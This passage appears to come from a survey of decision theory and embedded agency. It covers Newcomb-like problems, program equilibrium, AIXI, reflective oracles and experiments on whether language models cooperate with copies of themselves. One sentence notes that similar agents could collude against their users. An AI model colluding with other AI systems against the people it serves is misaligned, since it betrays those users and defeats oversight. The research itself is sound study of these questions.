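| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke (disputed) | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Blackmail over termites | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking itself does not cause cancer, and the agent would enjoy it. A naive evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, although abstaining cannot remove the lesion. Many defenders of evidential theory reject this result, arguing that the agent can already feel its urge to smoke and that, once it takes the urge into account, its choice reveals nothing more about the lesion.

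In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who is good at reading people finds somebody dying in the desert. The driver will take the hitchhiker to town only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay him $1,000 on arrival. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory would have no reason to pay once in town, so the driver leaves it in the desert. An agent that follows functional decision theory pays, because the driver's prediction depended on what its decision procedure would output in town.

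The blackmail case counts against evidential decision theory. A house may have termites that would do $1 million of damage. A reliable predictor who knows whether it does sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000, but only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. An evidential owner who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Being disposed to pay only means that the owner gets the letter when the house has none.

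### The case for functional decision theory and its critics

The main argument for functional decision theory is that agents who follow it end up better off. They get the million in Newcomb's problem, cooperate with their copies in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and get out of the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker. A causal agent that foresaw these situations would want to bind itself in advance to act differently from how causal decision theory recommends, but a functional agent wouldn't need to.

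Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds a case in which causal reasoning gives unstable advice. Death has predicted whether a traveller now in Damascus will be there or in Aleppo tomorrow, and will look in the predicted city. Deciding to flee to Aleppo is evidence that Death will be waiting there, which makes Damascus look safer, but deciding to stay makes Aleppo look safer. An agent using functional decision theory treats the prediction as depending on its own decision procedure, so it concludes that it cannot dodge Death and stays in Damascus to save the cost of the trip.

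Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a journal, published his objections in 2018. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round. Schwarz thought its point was significant but criticised its clarity, its treatment of earlier work and its arguments. The field's best-known decision theory therefore went through academic review, and Schwarz's criticisms had little to do with AI. Levinstein and Soares's paper on the same theory later passed review.

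In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends that he have children and be miserable. A defender can answer that the case works only if father and son ran the same procedure on the same information, which is far-fetched for people but common for copies of a program.

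William MacAskill, another philosopher, gave a starker example in a 2019 critique on LessWrong. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a visible bomb that will certainly kill whoever takes that box. A predictor placed the bomb because she predicted that the agent would choose the right-hand box. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box, which MacAskill considers absurd because the agent would burn to death to save $100.

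Defenders reply by judging the rule before anyone sees the bomb. An agent that always chooses the left-hand box will almost always find it empty. Even if it values its life at $10 million, the expected cost of the predictor's rare mistake is about $10⁻¹⁷, so the rule is well worth following. MacAskill points out that the agent in the example already knows the mistake has happened. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by how well agents who tend to make it generally fare or by what the agent knows when choosing.

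Appealing to success therefore cannot settle the question, because the two sides define success differently. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes authors for often leaving implicit what it means for a decision theory to perform well. The paper evaluates a theory by considering what would happen if everyone in a population were made to follow it. Under certain assumptions, the theory the paper proposes is optimal by this measure.

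MacAskill also objects that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. For example, whether two calculators compute the same function can depend on what their users take the symbols to mean. In the decision theory chapter of *Embedded Agency* on MIRI's website, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's "logical control" should be complete over exact copies and fall off sharply as the similarity weakens. They ask how this would work but don't give an answer. MacAskill's objection is not serious for two runs of the same neural network, but it is for a predictor that has only studied the agent's past behaviour.

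Philosophers have noticed the theory but have not adopted it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of Newcomb's problem, cites Yudkowsky and Soares's preprint alongside the classic papers by Nozick and Lewis.

### Imagining a choice that one does not make

Functional decision theory also requires agents to reason from false mathematical statements, and nobody has a satisfactory general theory of how to do this. If *F* is a fixed program and *x* a fixed input, the value of *F*(*x*) is a mathematical fact. To compare actions, the agent must work out what would follow if *F*(*x*) had a different value.

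Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that knows its own source code and may take either $5 or $10. The agent looks for proofs about what each action leads to, and it takes the $5 if it proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If such a proof exists, the agent will find it and take the $5. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is then true, because the agent does not take the $10 and in logic a false condition implies anything. So if the claim is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

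Making the agent uncertain about its own hardware doesn't reliably solve the problem. The agent might believe that it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect terrible results from taking it. Learning from occasional random experiments, as many machine learning systems do, works better but can also mislead. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might profit the applicant, since the interviewer could not foresee it, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy would never get the job.

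Updateless decision theory handles some of these cases. Suppose Alice is dealt a high or low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever her card is high. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, whereas never showing a card costs 25. An updateless agent keeps the low card hidden because it follows the policy it would have chosen before the deal. This requires that its earlier self could foresee every situation, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

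### Programs that read each other's source code

Game theorists found a way for programs to cooperate without deciding which theory of rational choice is correct. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit programs that play for them and can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching, since any other program would face defection. This works even if the players are entirely selfish and reason causally.

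Comparing the programs' text is fragile because an extra space in the opponent's code is enough to end cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced this comparison with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its logic is sound, no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

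Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. Let *S* be the statement that both cooperate. If *S* is provable, each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *S* is true. This reasoning can itself be proved from the programs' code, so Löb's theorem, which also prevents an agent from trusting its successor's proofs, gives a proof of *S*.

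The original FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs, so nobody could run it. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem extends the result to programs that examine only proofs up to some length *k*. For large enough *k*, the proof of mutual cooperation fits within this limit, even though each program is reasoning about the other's equally long search. A statement about that search can be far shorter than the search itself, because writing down the number *k* takes only about log *k* symbols.

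This kind of cooperation doesn't require proofs. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld described a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, the nested simulations end after about 1/ε steps on average, when one of them cooperates outright. Each earlier simulation copies that move, so both programs cooperate. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) moves further from formal logic. Its players write strategies in ordinary language, such as treating the other player as that player would treat them, and a language model judges what happens when two strategies meet. In one example, the model resolved the circularity by appealing to a "symmetric fixed point", which is plausible but guarantees much less than a proof.

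Commitments can also make conflicts worse. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) imagine two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource before either can see what the other has done. CLR studies safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2022. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used. For example, two sides could let their representatives bargain as before but replace any resulting fight with a harmless contest that has the same winner. According to CLR's *Announcing the safe Pareto improvements (SPI) fundamentals*, this work employs the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how to test language models for reasoning that would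 obstruct such agreements.

### Two papers at NeurIPS

Bell and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) covers value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose such a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times and currently one-boxes with probability π. The predictor runs a separate copy of the learner, with its own random numbers, and fills the opaque box if the copy one-boxes. The box is then full with probability π whatever the learner does in that round, so the average rewards are

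$$Q(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,\pi, \qquad Q(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,\pi + 1{,}000.$$

Two-boxing always appears $1,000 better, so the learner does it more often, π falls, and the learner stops getting the million. The best policy is to one-box every time, but the learner cannot converge to that policy.

More generally, Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it only chooses actions that are best given that the agent follows it. In some environments, no optimal policy is ratifiable, so the learner can never converge to an optimal policy. Every environment of the kind they study has at least one ratifiable policy, but in some of them a learner normally cannot settle on one, and its behaviour never stabilises.

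What the learner does depends heavily on how the predictor works. If the predictor foresees each individual choice instead of sampling from the policy, the learner finds a million after nearly every decision to one-box and learns to keep doing so. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported that simple learners chose the action with the higher expected utility in its versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The same learning algorithm can learn to take one box or both, so it does not follow one decision theory in all circumstances.

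*Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) builds on program equilibrium, in which agents can read each other's code. Full access to another agent's code or network weights is unrealistic and hard for agents to learn from, so Oesterheld and colleagues let each agent see only a single number measuring how different the two agents were. An agent might cooperate when the number is low and defect when it is high. They proved that a suitable measure allows the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency. They also trained small neural networks to play such games. Networks trained from scratch tended to end up defecting, but cooperation could survive further selfish training if the networks had first been trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

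Both papers turn a philosophical puzzle into something that a machine learning referee can assess. Bell and colleagues ask where a familiar class of algorithms converges, and a referee can check the answer without deciding whether one-boxing is rational. Oesterheld and colleagues offer a theorem about selfish players and a training method that others can rerun. Neither paper needs a theory of what would follow if a program's output were different. However, both describe only what certain learners will do and leave open how an agent ought to choose.

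### What language models answer

*A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld and others, 2024) was the first large test of how language models reason about such problems. Some questions have an agreed answer, such as what an agent following causal decision theory would do in a given situation. Others measure models' attitudes using choices on which the theories differ. Attitudes varied widely among the models of 2024, and more capable models tended to give answers more in line with evidential decision theory.

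The dataset is now called DTBench. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that it has 407 questions with agreed answers and 130 about attitudes, and that random guessing would get 40% of the first group right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the questions with agreed answers (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). Frontier models have thus nearly mastered the textbook part of the subject, including questions about copies of themselves.

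*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asked 100 times each which decision theory is correct, named functional decision theory every time. The attitude questions cannot confirm that the models reason this way, because evidential and functional theory agree on nearly all of them. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses Anthropic's finding that its more capable models agree more with evidential theory on these questions. It quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the trend reflects another pattern that the test cannot quite measure, presumably his own functional decision theory. One of the dataset's creators replied with a breakdown of 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential theory. Functional theory gives the same answer as evidential theory on 13 of them, so most of the disagreement is not evidence for Yudkowsky's reading.

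*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes an informal check of seven models from early 2026. (A "thirder" gives a particular answer to an unrelated probability puzzle.) All seven one-boxed, and every model that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke. This combination fits both functional decision theory and the more sophisticated kind of evidential decision theory. A follow-up test reduced the $1 million prize to $1,001, which raises the predictor accuracy needed for one-boxing from 50.05% to about 99.95%. DeepSeek V3.2 assumed a 99% accurate predictor, calculated that one-boxing was worth about $990 and two-boxing about $1,010, and switched to two-boxing. Grok 4 made the same calculation but still took one box.

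These answers may partly repeat what the models have read. A comment quoted in *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing* points out that some models call the predictor "Omega", a name that writers on LessWrong use but most philosophers don't. The check also used only a few prompts per model, and small changes in wording altered the models' stated confidence.

### Models that play against similar models

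Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested models' choices instead of their opinions in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told nine models how similar their opponent was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and had each model play ten single-round prisoner's dilemmas at each level. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models always defected when the reported similarity was 0% and, as it rose, switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often giving the causal argument that its choice could not affect the other player's. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

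A simple calculation explains why the switch comes where it does. Let *b* be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice, and use the earlier game in which paying one point gives the other player two. Paying is worth

$$b \cdot 1 + (1-b)\cdot(-1) = 2b - 1.$$

The value of refusing depends on what the opponent does when it does not match the agent's choice. If it defects, refusing is worth nothing, and paying is better once *b* exceeds one half. If it does the opposite of what the agent does, refusing is worth 2(1 − *b*), and paying is better only once *b* exceeds three quarters. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, though the first was much more common. The reasoning was mostly about the model's own payoff and hardly ever about the players' joint welfare.

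The models were poor at judging whether the similarity score was informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated these scores as noise, but at a reported 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Cooperating because of such a score would be a mistake under every decision theory discussed here, because matching coin tosses are no evidence of how an opponent will choose.

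Kundu and colleagues also computed real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers on existing tests. With scores based on personality questions or moral dilemmas, the models mostly cooperated and recovered about 72% of the optimal welfare. They nearly always defected when the scores came from a hard academic exam on which their answers differed a lot. More cooperation is not always desirable, since similar agents could collude against their users.

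Training can change these tendencies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* trained Kimi K2.6 on the game above, played against copies of itself. Training sampled 16 answers at a time for each of 32 prompts, scored each answer by how it did against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If a fraction *c* of the other answers cooperate, cooperating earns 2*c* − 1 points and defecting earns 2*c*. Defecting always earns one point more, so training favours it, even though every answer earns less when all defect than when all cooperate.

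Training also changed Kimi's answers to questions outside the game. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and two changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with one's copy, the model said yes in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with none before training.

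The experimenters built this environment to make the effect easy to see, and they do not know how strong it would be in commercial training. One reader who generally favours functional decision theory argued that even this theory probably recommends defection here. The scoring supports that view, since a group of all cooperators gets no more reinforcement than a group of all defectors.

### How much of the theory these results need

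Researchers don't need decision theory to measure how often a model cooperates, but they do need it to interpret the results. For example, GPT 5.4 mini's refusal to cooperate at 100% similarity looks like a failure to understand the question until one knows that causal reasoning requires refusing. Without the distinction between causal and evidential reasoning, it would also be hard to explain why a model's philosophical opinions should change after it plays a game for points.

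Bell and colleagues' theorem nearly predicts the result with Kimi. It does not strictly apply, because the experimenters reinforced whole answers rather than having Kimi learn a value for each action. But the mechanism is the same in both cases. A learner that compares actions while its copies' behaviour stays fixed will drift towards defection. This matters in practice to anyone who trains many copies of a model together, whichever decision theory they think is correct.

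The parts of the subject most specific to agent foundations have contributed less so far. Philosophers developed the distinction between causal and evidential decision theory from the 1960s to the 1980s. No experiment described here depends on Löb's theorem or on a solution to the puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills, and Kundu and colleagues explain their models' choices with a fairly simple extension of standard game theory. Even one of DTBench's authors knows of no case in which functional theory clearly differs from an updateless version of evidential theory. There is a tentative plan to add more questions like Parfit's hitchhiker to DTBench, which would at least show whether a model keeps to a policy it would have chosen earlier once doing so no longer benefits it.

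## Agents that are part of the world they model

A decision theory specifies how an agent should use its predictions of other players, but not how to make them. If the other players are predicting the agent at the same time, accurate predictions are hard even to define, and unlimited computing power does not help. Much of the theoretical work on this problem starts from AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

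### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI acts in turns. On turn *k* it takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, and it lives for *m* turns. It chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that describes a possible environment. A universal computer *U* runs *q* on AIXI's actions, and *q* outputs observations and rewards. The formula includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far, and a program of $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit halves its weight. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima cover the turns ahead. The sums average over what the environment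 might do, and the maxima represent the assumption that AIXI will choose the best action on every later turn.

Suppose AIXI has one move remaining and only two programs fit its past, one 10 bits long and one 12 bits long. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one. In the shorter program, going left earns 1 point and going right earns nothing. In the longer one, going left earns nothing and going right earns 3. Going left therefore scores 4 × 1 = 4 and going right scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI goes left.

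*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as apparently the first complete theory of an optimal agent for any computable environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit of a measure of intelligence. This measure averages the total reward an agent can expect over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI scores highest by definition because it maximises the same average. It also explores without a separate exploration rule, because an action that would show which program correctly describes the environment has a higher expected reward whenever AIXI can use the information later.

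### What AIXI leaves out

In AIXI's formula, the environment receives the agent's actions but cannot change the calculation that produces them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as treating its policy as fixed, whatever happens around it. A delivery robot running AIXI could consider the hypothesis that its actions stop having any effect once somebody removes its processor, but not the hypothesis that tampering with the processor makes it choose different actions.

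AIXI's hypotheses also leave out AIXI itself. Each hypothesis is a program, and no program can compute exactly what AIXI does, partly because it would have to determine which candidate programs will run forever without producing another output. If the world contains a second AIXI, none of the first one's hypotheses describes that world correctly. The first AIXI then lacks a grain of truth, meaning that its prior assigns zero probability to the true environment.

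Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, discusses how much harm the lack of a grain of truth does. AIXI can still predict fairly well. Over its whole life, its predictions fall short of those of any given program by at most a fixed amount, about 100 bits for a program 100 bits long. But without a grain of truth, its probabilities may oscillate forever, be badly calibrated, or lead to wrong conclusions about causes. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume a grain of truth.

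### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists faced this difficulty before AIXI existed. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, learn about one another by Bayes' rule and always choose the best response to their beliefs. If each player's prior gives some probability to what the others actually do, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

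Priors that meet this condition are surprisingly hard to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that works. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other follows one of a list of strategies. Strategy *n* is to cooperate until round *n*, or until the other player defects, and to defect from then on. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect forever. That response is on the list, so both players have a grain of truth.

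If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response to the list is no longer on it. Adding that response changes the other player's beliefs and therefore the other player's best response, which may also be missing. The solution has to be a set of strategies that contains the best responses to every reasonable belief about the set. Before 2016, researchers knew such sets only for toy examples, and several impossibility theorems suggested that larger ones would be hard to find.

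### Oracles that answer at random

Agents cannot always predict each other by simulation. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match, while the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that predicts the other by running its code, both run forever. Even if both could predict perfectly, no outcome would be consistent, because whoever was about to lose would switch.

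Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, get around this with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. A question consists of a program *M* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle *O* is reflective if

$$P(M=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1, \qquad P(M=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0.$$

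When the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. This exception removes the paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and both answers are allowed.

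An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions by asking which has the higher expected utility. In matching pennies, let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that the first and second player show heads. The first player in effect asks whether *y* is greater than one half, and shows heads if so. The second player asks whether *x* is less than one half, and shows heads if so. If *y* were greater than one half, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and *y* would be 0, a contradiction. Similar reasoning rules out every combination except *x* = *y* = ½, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, even though they treat each other as ordinary parts of the environment, without being told which parts are players.

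The proof that reflective oracles exist resembles the construction of a logical inductor. It starts with a table listing the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question. The table determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers are acceptable. A fixed-point theorem related to Brouwer's guarantees that at least one table gives acceptable answers for the behaviour it produces. The proof requires that the oracle can answer randomly, because otherwise a small change in a program's behaviour could force the oracle's answer to jump from one value to the other.

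This proof does not show how to find the table. Leike and colleagues, who worked at the Australian National University and MIRI, gave a search procedure that does. It guesses rounded answers to the first question, then to the first two, and so on. At each stage it checks the guesses by running the programs for a limited number of steps, and it backtracks when the guesses fail. The answer to any particular question eventually stops changing, but no one can tell when that has happened. An oracle of this kind cannot be used to decide whether a program halts, because its random answers do not give enough information.

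Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set. This solves the grain of truth problem, so Bayesian agents that know which game they are playing converge to near-equilibrium play.

Agents that don't know the rules of the game they are playing may never reach equilibrium. Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, where the first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the time, though it could win every round by showing the opposite of the first player's coin. But if it is nearly certain that any change of behaviour will cost it all future reward, it will never try one and never learn that it is wrong. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis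 at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this converge to near-equilibrium play even in unknown games. The follow-up *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* tightens the proofs and extends the oracles to agents with more than two actions.

These agents still need unlimited computing power, so the theory doesn't address logical uncertainty. The oracle also solves part of the players' coordination problem. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it, so drivers who share an oracle have in effect already agreed on a side, whereas real drivers have to find a convention.

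### AIXI with its own actions in the sequence

A simpler way to put AIXI into its world is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. It would consider programs that generate the whole history, actions included, instead of programs that turn actions into observations. Researchers had generally assumed that this fails, which was one reason for developing the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter, who call the modified agent joint AIXI, examined whether that assumption was true.

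Their main negative result concerns a very simple environment that repeats each of the agent's actions back to it. Ordinary AIXI's predictor learns this quickly. But for some sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the correct observations shrinks to zero. After each action, joint AIXI gives more weight to the programs that predicted it, so a program that guesses the agent's actions well can become influential even if it predicts the environment poorly.

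But the failure is partly an artefact of how the predictor handles programs that stop producing output. Such programs leave some probability unassigned. Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1 allows joint AIXI's predictor to learn to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but they leave the question open.

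The negative result also depends on an adversary picking the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce a harmful sequence, so nobody has yet shown that it behaves badly in an ordinary environment. Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless prefer the version with reflective oracles, which they call "perhaps underappreciated". Successively better approximations to it exist, which nobody has shown for AIXI without allowing a small margin of error. They think the reflective version's main weakness is that it still has unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

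### Cooperation between agents that predict themselves

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, the 2023 NeurIPS paper by Catt and colleagues, keeps two sets of beliefs, one about the environment and one about the agent's own policy. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, merge the two. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and what the agent observes. When the agent considers an action *a* after a history *h*, it reweights each universe λ by how strongly that universe predicted the action:

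$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Here ρ is the agent's overall prediction, averaged over all the universes. An agent's own choice is therefore evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents, as in evidential decision theory. The formula fails if an action has zero probability under ρ, which is the 0/0 problem that Demski and Garrabrant described for Emmy. Meulemans and colleagues require every action to have positive probability, and a broad enough set of universes ensures this.

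In the game where each player can give up one point to give the other player two, such an agent gives up the point if it thinks the other player is more than 75% likely to match its choice, whichever choice it makes. An agent that treats the two choices as unrelated keeps its point.

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, every agent responds as well as possible given its own beliefs about how its behaviour relates to that of others. In an embedded equilibrium, these beliefs are also correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium and, under further conditions, approach an embedded equilibrium. Both kinds allow copies of the same agent to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, which a Nash equilibrium does not.

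The agents can expect others to resemble them without being told, because a prior that favours short programs makes resemblance likely from the start. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000, while describing two copies of one agent takes only slightly more than 1,000. Other things being equal, the universe with the copies therefore starts with a vastly greater weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under any prior of this kind some pairs of policies and environments are linked as strongly as one likes. The pairs in the basic proof are contrived, and the theorem does not show how strong the link would be between two given systems.

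This approach also avoids the problem of working out what would follow if a fixed program had a different output, which is still unsolved in functional decision theory. The agent does not know exactly which program it is, so it can imagine different actions without imagining that mathematics is false. The drawback is that the agent is uncertain about itself in a way that an agent able to read its own source code need not be.

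To give their agents a grain of truth, the researchers use reflective oracles and a new universal predictor of their own, which the programs among its hypotheses can consult. Like the oracles, the predictor ensures consistency only if all agents share it. The agents remain uncomputable, and the paper, about 200 pages long, contains theorems rather than experiments with trained models. Self-prediction also makes unfounded fears harder to correct. An agent can believe that merely departing from its usual behaviour is strong evidence that it lives in a terrible universe, and it will then never change that behaviour. For any deterministic policy, however bad, some beliefs of this kind make that policy look best to the agent.

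Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance to language models, which also predict a single stream containing their own actions and observations, in their case as text. But a language model learns through small adjustments to its weights over a huge number of separate documents, instead of updating beliefs over one continuous life. Whether such training can approximate the ideal predictions is an open problem.

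### An agent simulated by its environment

Researchers in continual learning, who study systems that never stop learning, came to embedded agents from a different starting point, the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is always too large for an agent to learn a final best policy, so the agent does better to keep adjusting. Experimenters usually impose this limit on the agent by hand, for example by restricting its memory. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead obtain the limit by placing the agent inside its environment.

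Lewandowski and colleagues model the environment as a computer that can run any program and whose parts all follow the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of such a grid, so it is always smaller than its environment. Some of its cells serve as inputs, some serve as outputs, and the rest hold its memory and learning rule. They prove that if the rest of the grid influences the patch only through its inputs, the patch is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that sees part of an infinitely large environment.

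They then propose a goal for the agent, which they call interactivity. If $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest one that does so when given *y*, interactivity is

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}).$$

An agent that always presses the same button scores close to zero, because its future is simple to begin with. An agent that presses buttons at random also scores close to zero, because its past does not help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but follows from experience. The researchers prove that the highest possible score depends on the agent's capacity.

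Nobody can compute *K* in general, so in practice they compare the errors of two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one that keeps learning and one that stays frozen. They prove that an agent maximising this quantity does worse if it stops learning. This result follows largely from how the score is defined, since the two predictors are identical once learning stops, which makes the score zero. The proof does not show that an agent with some other goal, such as delivering parcels, would have to learn forever.

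In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep linear policy networks sustained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves. Adding layers raised the score considerably, while widening them raised it only a little. Networks with the standard ReLU nonlinearity collapsed into unpredictable actions. The predictor was always linear, which may have favoured linear policies. The setting is useful for comparing learning algorithms, but it contains no outside world or other agents, so it does not address the problems of mutual prediction.

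### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine learning researchers have their own theory of predictions that affect their subject. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced it at ICML in 2020 under the name performative prediction. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest and so make default more likely. In their framework, the data come from a distribution $D(\theta)$ that depends on the model θ in use. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data that it brings about:

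$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\bigl[\ell(z;\theta')\bigr],$$

where ℓ measures the prediction error.

Suppose a navigation app forecasts how many cars will cross a bridge in an hour, and drivers respond so that 1,000 − θ/2 cars cross when the forecast is θ. If the app starts at 1,000 and always replaces its forecast with the last number it observed, it will forecast 500, then 750, then 625, and settle near 667, where the forecast matches the traffic it produces. If drivers react more strongly, so that 2,000 − 1.5θ cars cross, a forecast of 800 would be stable, but updating the forecast in the same way will not reach it. Starting from 900, the app forecasts 650, then 1,025, then 463, and gets further from 800 each time.

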